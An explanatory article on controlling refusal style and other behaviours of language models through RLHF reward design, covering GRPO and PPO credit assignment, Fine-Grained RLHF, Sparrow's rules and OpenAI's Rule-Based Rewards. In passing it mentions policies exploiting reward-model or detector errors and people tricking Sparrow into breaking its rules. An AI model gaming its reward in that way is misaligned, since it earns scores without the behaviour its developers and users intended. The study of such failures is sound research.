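# Controlling refusal style, tone and other specific behaviours of language models through reward design

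## Why one score for a whole response gives weak control over its parts

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer. It comes late in the making of a chat assistant, after the model has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and from sample conversations to answer a question instead of just continuing the text. RLHF then adjusts what kind of answer the model gives. Much of the effect is on manner, such as the length and warmth of answers and the wording of refusals.

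The RLHF Book, an online textbook, gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One possible reply tells the user to practise a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. Another first acknowledges that this sounds stressful, then suggests a single practice run and some rest. The two replies give nearly the same advice, and RLHF is the training stage that makes an assistant lean towards one or the other.

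Developers often want specific behaviours, such as refusals that don't moralise or warmth without flattery. Standard RLHF gives weak control over these because it gives each whole response a single score, called a sequence-level reward, which doesn't show which quality or sentence is responsible for it. It isn't obvious how much this matters, since the training algorithms can recover part of the missing information.

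### How RLHF works

The process starts when an annotator reads a prompt and two responses to it and picks the better one. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, mention clarity, relevance and accuracy as criteria annotators might apply. Whatever criteria they use, the dataset typically records only which response they picked.

Developers then train a reward model on these pairs. This is usually a language model too, with an extra layer that turns its internal representation of the text at the final token into one number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. The usual training objective comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which ties the gap between two scores to the chance that people prefer one response to the other:

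P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, b) − r(x, a)))

If two responses have equal scores, people should prefer each one half the time. If one scores 1 point higher, people should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it scores 0.2 higher, only about 55%.

Reinforcement learning is the last step. Researchers call the model under training the policy, because it works as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. The policy writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

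Σ_t A_t · ∇ log π(token t | prompt and earlier tokens)

The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes token t more likely. A_t is the advantage, which measures how much better than expected the token or the response turned out. The update makes the token more probable in that context if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

The update therefore works token by token, while the reward arrives all at once. Writing T for the position of the last token and R(x, y) for the reward model's score of the finished response:

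r_t = 0 for t < T, and r_T = R(x, y)

In many other uses of reinforcement learning, later rewards count for less. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; web edition: the RLHF Book), practitioners leave this discounting out of RLHF because they are optimising the whole response rather than its individual tokens.

A reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that pursues its scores hard enough may find text that scores well and reads badly. Trainers therefore add a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the model's starting behaviour. With the penalty, the policy is trying to maximise the average of

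R(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

where π_ref is the starting model and β sets the size of the charge.

PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization) are two common algorithms for the update, and they differ mainly in how they calculate the advantage, A_t. PPO trains a separate value model to predict, at every token, how much reward is still to come. It calculates the advantage relative to that prediction, so the advantage can differ from one token to the next. GRPO, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), has no value model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the response gets the result as its advantage. Both algorithms also limit how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability.

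### A refusal in four sentences

Suppose a user asks how to get into a partner's locked phone, and the policy answers:

1. I'm sorry.
2. I can't help you get into someone else's phone.
3. Reading a partner's private messages is a serious breach of trust, and you should ask yourself why you want to do it.
4. If something in the relationship is worrying you, I can help you work out how to raise it.

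Suppose a model refuses a request with an apology, a statement of inability, a lecture and an offer of an alternative. The developer wants to keep everything except the lecture. The lecture lowers the reward model's score by 0.2, but the offer is good and the response still scores 1.2. Three other samples for the same prompt score 0.4, 0.1 and −0.5.

The group's average score is 0.3 and its standard deviation is about 0.61, so the winning response has a GRPO advantage of (1.2 − 0.3) / 0.61, or about 1.47. Every token in all four sentences gets the same advantage, so the update makes both the good offer and the lecture more likely.

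The opposite mistake can happen in the same group. Say the response that scored −0.5 contained no lecture but ended in a useless suggestion. Its advantage of about −1.31 applies to the whole text, including the point where the policy went straight from the statement of inability to the suggestion. Training on these samples therefore moves the policy towards lecturing, even though the reward model gives lectures lower scores.

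### What averaging repairs

This is less serious than it looks, because one group of samples gives only an estimate. Over many groups, lectures also appear with mediocre offers, and refusals without lectures appear with good ones. Averaging over the groups leaves the expected score that follows each choice.

Consider the moment after the second sentence, when the policy either begins a lecture (with probability p) or skips it. Let Q_L and Q_N be the expected final scores in the two cases. The average push on the log-odds of lecturing is then

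p(1 − p)(Q_L − Q_N)

This expression doesn't depend on the apology, or on the quality of the offer, provided that offers are equally good in both cases. If the lecture lowers the score by 0.2, the push is −0.2 · p(1 − p), which is negative, so on average training discourages the lecture.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that subtracting a baseline from the score leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and can make the gradient less noisy, as long as the baseline is independent of the chosen token. The average score of the *other* responses in the group meets this condition exactly. GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group, which by itself only rescales the update. It also divides by the standard deviation, which departs from the basic method by giving extra weight to prompts whose responses all score nearly alike. The formal derivation doesn't justify this step or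 the common practice of dividing by the number of tokens. The gradient is therefore unbiased for the basic method but only roughly so for GRPO.

Because of the factor p(1 − p), firmly established habits are the hardest for this kind of training to change. The push is 0.05 when half of the refusals contain a lecture, but only about 0.004 when 98% do. At that 98% rate, about 85% of groups of eight samples contain no lecture-free refusal, so they provide no information about how much a lecture lowers the score.

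PPO has a further answer, since its value model already gives some credit to individual tokens. In its simplest form, the advantage at a token is

A_t = r_t + V(after token t) − V(before token t)

where V is the value model's prediction of the reward to come. Suppose that half of the refusals lecture. The value model predicts 0.9 once a lecture has begun, 1.1 where the response moves directly to the offer, and 1.0 before the choice. Beginning the lecture then has an advantage of −0.1 and skipping it has +0.1, whatever the final score turns out to be. With an accurate value model, PPO would locate the cost of the lecture quite precisely, from a single score per response.

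An accurate value model is hard to train. *DeepSeekMath* notes that usually only the last token has a score, which may complicate training a value model that is accurate at every token. The value model is also typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment, which is working out which parts of a response earned its reward. It describes the quality of PPO's per-token predictions as debated. It also calls a single advantage for every token a crude approximation that still works for shorter responses. Typical RLHF responses, at around 500 tokens, are short by the survey's standards.

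In practice, RLHF has worked well with end-of-response scores, and Xiao and Zhu offer two reasons. Each token's training signal includes the reward that arrives later, so a score given at the end still reaches every position. They also argue that people can often judge language properly only in the context of the whole text, which makes the final score unusually informative. The second reason seems stronger for overall quality than for a trait like lecturing, which an annotator could spot in one sentence.

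### How faint the signal is

A signal can be right on average and still take a long time to show. Take n refusals with the lecture and n without, and compare their average scores. If scores for the same prompt otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n). The true difference is 0.2. For this to equal two standard errors,

0.2 = 2 × √(2/n), which gives n = 200

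Detecting a 0.2 drop in the score caused by the lecture takes about 200 responses with the lecture and 200 without. Even then, chance will leave the observed difference below two standard errors roughly half the time. Halving the effect to 0.1 raises the number needed to 800 of each. If the third sentence were scored alone, with the same 0.2 drop and a standard deviation of 0.2, only 8 of each would be needed.

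Whether 400 responses is a lot depends on the setting. The training run in *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question and used a batch size of 1,024, so 400 responses would fit in one batch. But that run used only mathematics problems. If refusals make up 2% of responses in a general training mix, a batch of 1,024 has about 20 of them, and collecting 400 takes about 20 batches. The algorithm updates the model after every batch, so the lecture rate and every other small trait of the refusals drift randomly while the true signal slowly adds up.

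Several authors treat this weak control as an unsolved problem. Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, attributes it to the reward model typically giving feedback only after the policy has generated the entire response. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the sequence-level update simple and scalable but says it does not fully solve credit assignment among tokens. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) mentions recent attempts to improve on GRPO's uniform credit.

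*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides one score among sentences and words. Appendix D attributes three kinds of instability to the single end-of-response reward: correlated advantages, high variance and sensitivity to length.

The argument about correlation starts from the approximation A_t ≈ R(y) − V(s_t), where V(s_t) is the value model's prediction at token t. If V(s_t) is small compared with R(y), nearly all advantages in a response share the sign of R(y), and one update pushes all the tokens the same way. The argument depends heavily on this assumption, which describes a value model that has barely learned anything. A trained one would predict something close to the average score, and the advantages would then differ in sign. The argument arguably fits GRPO better than PPO, the algorithm the paper discusses, because GRPO gives all tokens in a response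 the same advantage by construction and so requires no assumption about a value model.

The appendix treats the score as a random quantity and shows that, without discounting, the variance of A_t is at least Var(R) − 2 Cov(R, V(s_t)). If the value model's predictions barely track the score, the covariance is near zero, so A_t varies at least about as much at each token as the whole response's score does. Chen and colleagues add that this affects earlier tokens more. The inequality alone doesn't establish that, because Var(R) is the same at every position, and discounting would give it less weight for early tokens. A likelier reason is that the value model has less text to go on near the start of a response, so its predictions track the final score less well.

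If the advantages share a sign and the token gradients don't tend to cancel, the expected squared size of the summed gradient grows at least linearly with the number of tokens. Long responses then affect the parameters more than short ones, so a lecturing refusal would have more effect than a plain one, whether its score reinforces or discourages it. Chen and colleagues note that this doesn't necessarily encourage longer outputs. Averaging the update over the tokens in each response, as the standard GRPO objective does, should remove much of the effect.

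These points make it plausible that a single score gives a noisy training signal, particularly under GRPO or with a poor value model, but they don't show that it trains the policy towards the wrong behaviour.

### Four ways control can fail

If a model's refusals are still preachy after a training run, noise is one possible cause, but there are others, and they need different fixes.

A single score may not reflect a particular behaviour, or may change in the wrong direction in response to it. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found something like this for refusal style. In the study, 480 participants rated 3,840 responses to ambiguous requests, in five styles ranging from flat refusal to full compliance. Among the styles short of full compliance, participants preferred "partial compliance", which gives general information on the topic without actionable detail and never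 explicitly refuses. It reduced positive perceptions, such as helpfulness and satisfaction, less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Six reward models, including a general-purpose model acting as judge, then scored the same five styles. They often ranked partial compliance last among the refusal styles, and several ranked flat refusal first when the request came with a malicious motive.

That study doesn't settle which style is best. The participants were US-based crowdworkers playing assigned roles, and they liked full compliance most, even in the malicious role. The definition of partial compliance also includes deliberate vagueness, so a developer who wants candid refusals might agree with the reward models' scores. But a developer who does want partial compliance can't get it by training on those scores, and better credit assignment would only teach the policy to avoid it sooner.

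The score may instead mix the behaviour with other qualities. An annotator comparing two refusals weighs safety, accuracy, tone and usefulness together to make one choice. If the refusals that lecture also tend to refuse most clearly, the reward model may learn to reward lecturing. Even when it correctly penalises lecturing, the developer can't increase that penalty separately without relabelling or retraining. The natural fix is a separate score for each criterion, such as whether the refusal is judgmental.

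Another failure occurs in the GRPO example, where the training algorithm spreads credit over all tokens. The reward model captured how much the lecture lowered the score, but combining everything into one number for the whole text lost that information. Segment-level rewards, which score each sentence or phrase separately, are meant to preserve it.

Finally, what the policy learns in one situation can spread to others. All of its behaviour comes from the same parameters, so an update on refusals about phones also changes what it does with medical questions. This is often useful, because a developer couldn't cover every topic by hand. The RLHF Book says that RLHF generalises far better across domains than instruction fine-tuning, the earlier stage that trains on sample answers. But training a model not to lecture might also suppress a needed warning about mixing two medicines. References to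 goblins in GPT-5's answers are another example of a habit that spread. Scoring the right sentence for the right quality does little to prevent this unless the training data also includes situations in which the behaviour should stay as it was.

### Dividing a score and changing a score

Some finer-grained rewards divide the existing score among the parts of a response, while others change the total. The two can look alike in a training pipeline, but in principle only changing the total can alter which behaviour scores highest.

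The objective with the KL penalty has an exact solution, which Xiao and Zhu derive:

π_best(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The reward enters only through the total for the whole response.

Suppose β = 0.1 and the starting model lectures in 90% of these refusals, which is odds of 9 to 1, with the responses otherwise alike. If lecturing lowers the score by 0.2, the odds are multiplied by exp(−2), or about 0.135, which brings them to 1.2 to 1. The best policy therefore still lectures about 55% of the time. Even perfect training without noise would end up there, because 0.2 is small relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting behaviour.

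We can divide the score of 1.2 among the sentences, giving 0.2 to the apology, 0.5 to the statement of inability, −0.2 to the lecture and 0.7 to the offer. If the segment rewards add up to the old total for every possible response, R(x, y) is unchanged, so the best policy is too, and perfect training still ends at 55%. The division does affect how quickly and smoothly the policy gets there. Each token is credited with the rewards from its own sentence onwards, so the lecture's tokens are credited with −0.2 and 0.7 but no longer with the rewards for the two earlier sentences. Random variation in those sentences therefore stops adding noise to the lecture's credit, and a value model can learn from rewards that arrive sooner.

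If we add a criterion for which a separate grader (a language model that judges whether a response meets a stated criterion) subtracts a further 0.5 for any lecture, the total penalty becomes 0.7. The odds of a lecture then fall by a factor of exp(−7), and the best policy lectures in less than 1% of these refusals. The grader doesn't need to identify which sentence contains the lecture. Its penalty can be applied at the last token with the rest of the reward and still change the best policy, although learning will be noisier than if the penalty were applied at the lecture itself.

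The argument about dividing a score depends on conditions that real systems don't always meet, such as having no discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99 per token, a reward 100 tokens ahead keeps only about 37% of its value, so moving part of the score to an earlier sentence changes the effective total.

Another condition is that the algorithm uses true returns, crediting each token with all the rewards that it can affect. A method that credits each sentence only with its own score doesn't meet this condition, because it ignores whether an opening leads to a good offer. The condition can also fail when the scorer reads the whole response before scoring each sentence, because the second sentence's score may then depend on the fourth. Algorithms usually drop the rewards that come before a token, assuming that the token can't affect them, so the policy gradient could leave out part of the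 fourth sentence's effect even if the rewards add up correctly.

Normalisation can also stop the scores for parts of a response from adding up to the reward for the whole. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that scores every reasoning step, normalises these scores across the group, and credits each token with the sum of the normalised scores from the steps that follow. The normalised scores need not add up to the reward for the final answer, and a response with more steps has more terms in its sum. This may well be useful in mathematics, but it changes what the policy is trained to maximise.

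When the conditions do hold, dividing a score is closely related to potential-based reward shaping, a result of Ng and colleagues from 1999 that Xiao and Zhu connect to RLHF. Choose any function Φ of the text so far, called the potential, and add its change at each token to the reward. Without discounting:

new r_t = r_t + Φ(after token t) − Φ(before token t)

Over a whole response, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving R(x, y) + Φ(end) − Φ(start). If Φ(end) is set to zero, the total reward for every response to a prompt shifts by the same amount, because Φ(start) depends only on the prompt, and the best policy stays the same. Setting Φ to the total score assigned so far divides the refusal's score in this way, provided that each sentence's score is final once the sentence ends. If Φ is the value function instead, the formula becomes PPO's one-step advantage, so PPO's value model already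 divides the score.

Dividing a score can still help. Developers train for a limited number of steps and rarely reach the best policy, so a division that speeds up learning about lectures could well produce a model that lectures less. But it can't correct errors in the score itself. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their own method can pass on a reward model's mistakes through the divided rewards.

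Many systems judge each segment afresh, and the sum of the segment rewards replaces the original total. This changes both where in the response the policy receives reward and what it is maximising, so either change could explain an improvement in refusals. Separating the two effects requires a control run in which the policy receives the entire new total at the last token.

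## Fine-Grained RLHF, which scores each sentence for several kinds of error

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to split the reward both by kind of error and by place in the response. Its method, Fine-Grained RLHF, gives each reward at the end of the phrase or sentence that it applies to. Developers had already trained separate reward models for separate qualities, but the system that the paper cites, by Glaese and colleagues, combined their scores into one reward per response.

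The paper reports an experiment on toxic language and one on question answering. The first changes only where in the text the reward is given, while the second also changes which kinds of error are scored.

### The combined reward

The reward for token t is

r_t = Σ_k Σ_j 1[t = T_jk] · w_k · R_k(x, y, j) − β · log(π(token t) / π_ref(token t))

The index k runs over the kinds of error. Each kind has its own reward model, R_k, and its own way of dividing the response into segments, indexed by j. A segment can be a phrase, a sentence or the whole response. T_jk is the position of the segment's last token, and the bracket equals 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere, so each segment's score is added at its last token. The weight w_k sets how much that kind of error counts. The final term is the KL penalty, which applies at every token.

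With one reward model and one segment covering the whole response, this becomes the standard RLHF reward. Both methods train with ordinary PPO.

### Detoxification: the same total, paid sentence by sentence

In the toxicity experiment, GPT-2 large continues prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 sentences from the web that tend to draw toxic text out of language models. The reward comes from Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector that scores text from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (toxic). Write P for that score. The baseline run pays 1 − P(y) at the last token. The sentence-level run pays each sentence the drop in toxicity that it causes:

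reward for sentence j = P(sentences 1 to j − 1) − P(sentences 1 to j)

Suppose the score is 0 for empty text, 0.1 after one sentence, 0.6 after two and 0.5 after three. The three sentences then receive rewards of −0.1, −0.5 and +0.1. The second sentence gets the largest penalty because it raises the score most, and the third gets a small positive reward because it dilutes the second and lowers the score.

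When we add up the payments, the intermediate scores cancel, which leaves

P(empty text) − P(y) = [1 − P(y)] + [P(empty text) − 1]

The first bracket is the baseline reward, and the second does not depend on the response. This is potential-based shaping, with 1 − P(text so far) as the potential, so both rewards have the same best policy for a given KL penalty. Any difference in results must come from how well PPO learns from each reward.

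| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large before training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| Whole-response reward | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| Sentence rewards | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The toxicity figure is the highest score among four samples for each prompt, averaged over prompts. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger model, GPT-2 XL, predicts the text, and is a rough measure of fluency (lower is better). Sentence rewards cut toxicity by nearly twice as much as the whole-response reward, with almost no loss of fluency. Toxicity also fell faster during training with sentence rewards.

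The two rewards differ only in where they are applied, but the runs also used different training settings. Wu and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each reward, choosing ones that gave similar perplexity. The KL weight β was 0.3 for the whole-response reward and 0.1 for the sentence rewards. Under the optimal policy, lowering a response's toxicity by 0.1 multiplies its odds by exp(0.1/0.3), or 1.4, in the baseline run and by exp(0.1/0.1), or 2.7, in the sentence-level run. Some of the drop in toxicity may therefore come from the lighter KL penalty. The penalty is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because the search also showed that a lighter penalty raises perplexity, yet the sentence-level run had the lower perplexity.

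A better value model for PPO might also have reduced the gain. To save memory, the researchers started it from GPT-2 base, which is much smaller than the policy. The responses were at most 48 tokens long, so the experiment provides little evidence about long answers. Perspective supplied both the reward and the final measurement, so the results can't show whether the policy learned to exploit the detector's errors.

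### Question answering: three kinds of error

For the other experiment, the researchers built QA-Feedback, a dataset of 5,301 questions with Wikipedia passages to answer them from. Many of the questions are ambiguous. A good answer to "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" names both Robert Borden and Arthur Meighen, who succeeded Borden that year.

The researchers first fine-tuned T5-large, an older Google language model, on 1,000 human-written answers. The resulting model then answered the remaining training questions. Crowdworkers highlighted any text in its answers that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and any facts that were wrong or that the passages didn't support. They also marked sentences in the passages with information that an answer had missed. Finally, they rewrote each answer to fix these problems.

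Two workers annotated the same 300 answers. They seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed on whether a sub-sentence (a stretch between commas or semicolons) had a relevance error in 83% of cases, and on whether a sentence had a factual error in 92%. For whether the whole answer was complete, the figure was 85%. The researchers chose the scoring units to match, and trained three reward models:

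- The relevance model gives each sub-sentence +1 if it finds no error and −1 if it finds one.
- The factuality model does the same for each sentence, with the passages as evidence.
- The completeness model gives the whole answer one score. It learned from pairs of answers, in which the better one covered more of the passage sentences behind the worker's corrected version.

The same workers also compared pairs of whole answers, and the researchers used those choices for standard preference RLHF as a baseline. The fine-grained labels and the comparisons each took about six minutes per question and cost $1.65 on average. Writing a full answer by hand takes about 15 minutes.

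Workers didn't check the facts in text they had already marked as irrelevant, and the researchers left sentences with only a relevance error out of the factuality model's training data. During reinforcement learning, the factuality model still scores such sentences, although it wasn't trained on any.

### What the evaluation found

| Model | Sub-sentences without relevance errors | Sentences without factual errors | Completeness score |
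|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned T5-large | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 |
| Preference RLHF | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 |
| Fine-Grained RLHF | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |

These scores give Fine-Grained RLHF an advantage because they come from the three reward models it trained on, which preference RLHF didn't train on. But human annotators also judged that Fine-Grained RLHF made fewer errors of both kinds than preference RLHF. On completeness, they preferred Fine-Grained RLHF in 19.5% of cases and preference RLHF in 9.5%, with the rest tied.

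The overall comparison was closer, with annotators rating Fine-Grained RLHF better than preference RLHF in 30.5% of cases, worse in 24.5% and tied in 45%. On 200 test questions, that is 61 wins and 49 losses. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than a quarter of the time. It would much less often produce a gap as large as the one for completeness, 39 wins to 19 losses. The evidence is therefore stronger for improvement on the named qualities than for improvement overall. That is still useful for a developer who wants control over particular behaviours, and preference RLHF had an advantage in the overall comparison because it was trained directly on overall preferences.

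It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from where the rewards are placed in the text. The preference reward model picked the answer that people preferred only 57.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The completeness model reached 70.9% on its own pairs. Wu and colleagues infer from this that whole answers are harder to judge than specific errors, which seems right, but it also means that the baseline learned from a very noisy score. The comparison changes the quality of the labels, the kinds of error scored and the placement of the rewards all at once, and no control run gives the sum of the three scores as a single reward at the last token.

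### Weights as control knobs

Each kind of error has its own score, so the developer can weight each one separately. The researchers fixed the factuality weight at 0.5 and the completeness weight at 0.3, then trained the policy with three different relevance weights.

| Relevance weight | Sub-sentences without relevance errors | Sentences without factual errors | Completeness score | Average length |
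|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 110 |

Adjusting the weights gives developers control without any new annotation, but changing one weight affected every reported measure. Raising the weight on relevance also made answers shorter and less informative, and increased the rate of factual errors.

To see why, consider whether the policy should add one more sentence copied from the passages. Say the sentence has a 90% chance of passing as factual, and its two sub-sentences each have a 20% chance of passing as relevant. Leaving completeness aside, its expected reward is

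0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) + w × 2 × (0.2 − 0.8) = 0.4 − 1.2w

where w is the relevance weight. This comes to −0.08 at a weight of 0.4, +0.04 at 0.3 and +0.16 at 0.2. The relevance weight therefore works partly as a length control, because it decides whether background material pays for itself.

The same mechanism may explain most of the change in factuality. In the shortest answers, 76% of sentences have no factual error. If those answers were lengthened only with error-free copied text, that share would rise to about 82% and 84% at the two greater lengths, compared with the 82% and 86% in the table. The direct answers to the questions therefore need not have become much more accurate. More than 80% of the factual errors that annotators found were in those direct answers rather than in the background.

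The weights are also hard to compare because the rewards are given a different number of times per answer. An answer with four sentences, divided into ten sub-sentences, can earn between −3 and +3 for relevance at a weight of 0.3 and between −2 and +2 for factuality at a weight of 0.5, but it gets only one completeness score. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) lists this kind of sensitivity to scale among the standard problems with weighted sums of rewards, along with interference between conflicting preferences.

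Removing a reward model altogether has larger effects. The full method gave an average answer length of 102 on the development set. Training without the relevance model raised this to 179, and the policy copied long stretches of the passages, sometimes more than once. Without the factuality model, the average length fell to 78 and only 64% of sentences were rated factual, down from 73.5% before any reinforcement learning. Training without the completeness model had milder effects, mainly that answers left out relevant information.

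Even with all three reward models in use, the scores traded off against one another during training. Relevance rose for the first 250 steps and then declined, while completeness fell and then recovered. Factuality rose throughout.

Relevance and factuality also conflict in more recent work. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained models with five methods meant to make them more factual. One method, FactGRPO, rewards claims that evidence supports and includes a term for relevance, but the factuality term dominates. A true statement that doesn't address the prompt gets about the same reward as one that does, and 36% of the model's biographies contained such filler. The other methods' long answers had filler at least as often, so the reward may simply have failed to remove a tendency the model already had.

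### Why the knobs are not independent

The exact solution for the best policy makes the problem more precise. With several weighted scores, the best policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(Σ_k w_k R_k / β), where R_k now stands for a response's total score on quality k. Differentiating with respect to one weight shows how the average of any quality m responds to it:

change in average R_m per unit of w_k = Cov(R_m, R_k) / β

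The covariance is over the responses that the policy writes to a given prompt. If responses that score well on relevance tend to score badly on completeness, raising the weight on relevance lowers completeness. The weights act independently only where the scores are uncorrelated, and scoring each sentence separately doesn't remove the correlation.

For a quality's own weight, the covariance becomes a variance, which cannot be negative. With perfect training, putting more weight on a quality would therefore never lower it, but would barely raise it if nearly all responses already get the same score. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found something like this in *GDPO*, where they rewarded a model for solving mathematics problems correctly and for keeping answers under 4,000 tokens. The length limit was much easier to learn. After GRPO training, only 2.1% of answers on one hard benchmark exceeded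 it, and cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed that. The weight had to fall to 0.25 before answers clearly exceeded the limit more often.

To address this, they gave the length reward only when the answer was also correct. The share of overlong answers on that benchmark then rose to 29.2% under GRPO, and accuracy improved from 50.2% to 53.3%. Changing the weight also had steadier effects. Another approach adjusts the weights during training. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025), the weight on conciseness quickly settled near 0.2, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy, which takes longer to learn.

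Liu and colleagues also point out that GRPO can discard the detail that separate scores provide. If two responses to a prompt are scored on two yes-or-no criteria and one response meets neither, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it meets one or both, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. Their algorithm normalises each score separately before adding them, so the two cases get different advantages.

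Giving a score more weight can lower it. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained two models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to turn descriptions of business processes into diagrams, using scores for syntax, readability and faithfulness to the description. It then gave one score three times the weight of each of the others. In only one of the six runs that began with supervised fine-tuning did the favoured score beat its equal-weight level. In the smaller model's syntax run, the syntax score fell by 0.26, while the others fell by 0.05 or less. A trade-off between scores would not lower the favoured score in a perfectly trained policy, so unstable training is the more likely cause.

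Results were better without the fine-tuning stage, where the favoured score rose in five of six runs. But each setting had only one run, and two runs with mathematically identical rewards ended with syntax scores of 0.84 and 0.66. With that much variation, neither count is strong evidence about the weights' effect. Fine-Grained RLHF's own results are more convincing because they are averages of three runs and change in a consistent direction, but they cover only three settings of one weight on one task.

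### Limits of the experiments

Both policies have under a billion parameters, far fewer than current assistants. Larger models may need less help with credit assignment, or may be better at finding flaws in the reward models, and we can't tell from these experiments which matters more.

The relevance model is a weak point. It classified 69.6% of sub-sentences correctly, and its mistakes weren't random. The researchers looked at 20 of them, and all concerned background information, which is the material that the relevance weight controls. Random mistakes at the same rate would weaken the signal, giving a relevant sub-sentence +0.39 on average instead of +1, but it would still point the right way. With the actual mistakes, raising the weight gives the developer more of what the reward model counts as relevant, which differs from what people count as relevant in difficult cases.

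More accurate reward models might not always train better language models. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained T5 models on QA-Feedback with reward models of varying accuracy, and got the best results from moderately accurate ones. They suggest that policies overfit to the most accurate reward models. However, the reward models used to score the results were only about 70% to 78% accurate, so measurement error could explain part of the paradox.

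The error categories took a lot of manual work. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that each new task needs its own definitions, scoring units and reward models. They could also check facts and completeness against source passages, which a developer working on style wouldn't have.

Neither experiment tested refusals, and the closest either came to testing tone was measuring toxicity. The existing error categories would also work poorly for refusals. In the refusal about a partner's phone, the lecture on trust is on topic and makes no checkable factual claim, so the relevance and factuality models might both give it +1. A developer would have to define lecturing as a separate kind of error and collect labels for it.

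### From annotators to AI graders

Wu and colleagues asked whether a model such as GPT-4 could supply the fine-grained feedback in place of people, and later work has largely used models for this. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) calls the early studies with human labels on parts of a text a proof of concept, and says such annotation is too labour-intensive to reach the data volumes of modern training. As replacements, it describes using a strong language model to pick out the good and bad passages, or training a reward model to learn local scores from labels on whole responses. Researchers still use QA-Feedback, and *Merge and Guide* (2025) reuses its three reward models to study control over several qualities at once.

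The AI grader has also made it easier to add a new quality. In the set-up that *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes as existing practice, the grader receives the prompt, the response and one criterion from a written rubric, and outputs true or false. If the output is true, the response earns that criterion's weight. Adding a criterion therefore takes a sentence of instructions, whereas Fine-Grained RLHF needed thousands of annotated answers and another reward model. But each verdict covers the whole response, so this set-up still scores different kinds of error separately without identifying where in the response they occur.

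## OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards for refusal style

OpenAI has used AI graders of this kind to control how its models refuse. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) breaks a good refusal into short statements that are either true or false, such as "the response contains a short apology". A grader judges each statement, and a weighted sum of its judgements is added to the ordinary reward model's score during reinforcement learning. In principle, developers can change one trait of a refusal by changing one statement or one weight.

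The researchers wanted to rely less on human safety data. In one experiment, annotators ranked responses to users who talked about self-harm, and some favoured responses with the number of a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't help users in other countries. Correcting a preference like that often means relabelling old data or collecting new data, and a change in the safety policy can require the same work.

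### Sparrow, a precursor with human judges

DeepMind had already used separate rules to train Sparrow, a dialogue agent that looks up information for users. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules in plain language and asked people about each one separately. They used the answers to train a classifier that predicts whether a response breaks a given rule. Sparrow's reward was a preference model's score plus the average of the rule scores, and it was given at the end of each statement the agent made in the conversation.

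People who tried to trick Sparrow into breaking a rule succeeded 8% of the time. DeepMind (2022) reports that its original dialogue model broke the rules roughly three times as often. Sparrow also had preference training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules.

Mu and colleagues kept the idea of separate rules but changed how the rules produce a reward. Sparrow needed more than 14,000 human-annotated conversations, whereas OpenAI's grader is a language model that follows written instructions. Sparrow's plain average gives every rule the same weight and doesn't guarantee that the penalty for breaking a rule exceeds any resulting gain in the preference model's score. OpenAI's researchers instead fit the weights so that the total reward ranks responses in the intended order.

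### From a written policy to true-or-false statements

The method starts with a content policy, which sorts requests into categories, and a behaviour policy, which assigns a type of response to each category. For the experiments, the researchers wrote a simplified content policy covering four areas, namely erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. Each area includes borderline but acceptable requests, such as classifying a hateful text or summarising its history, because a model that learns only from harmful requests may start refusing acceptable ones too.

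If a user asks for instructions for committing a crime, the model should give a hard refusal, which briefly apologizes and says it can't help, with nothing added. If a user expresses a wish to harm themselves or asks how to, the model should give a soft refusal, which acknowledges how they feel and gently encourages them to seek help, but doesn't give them a method. The model should comply with acceptable requests.

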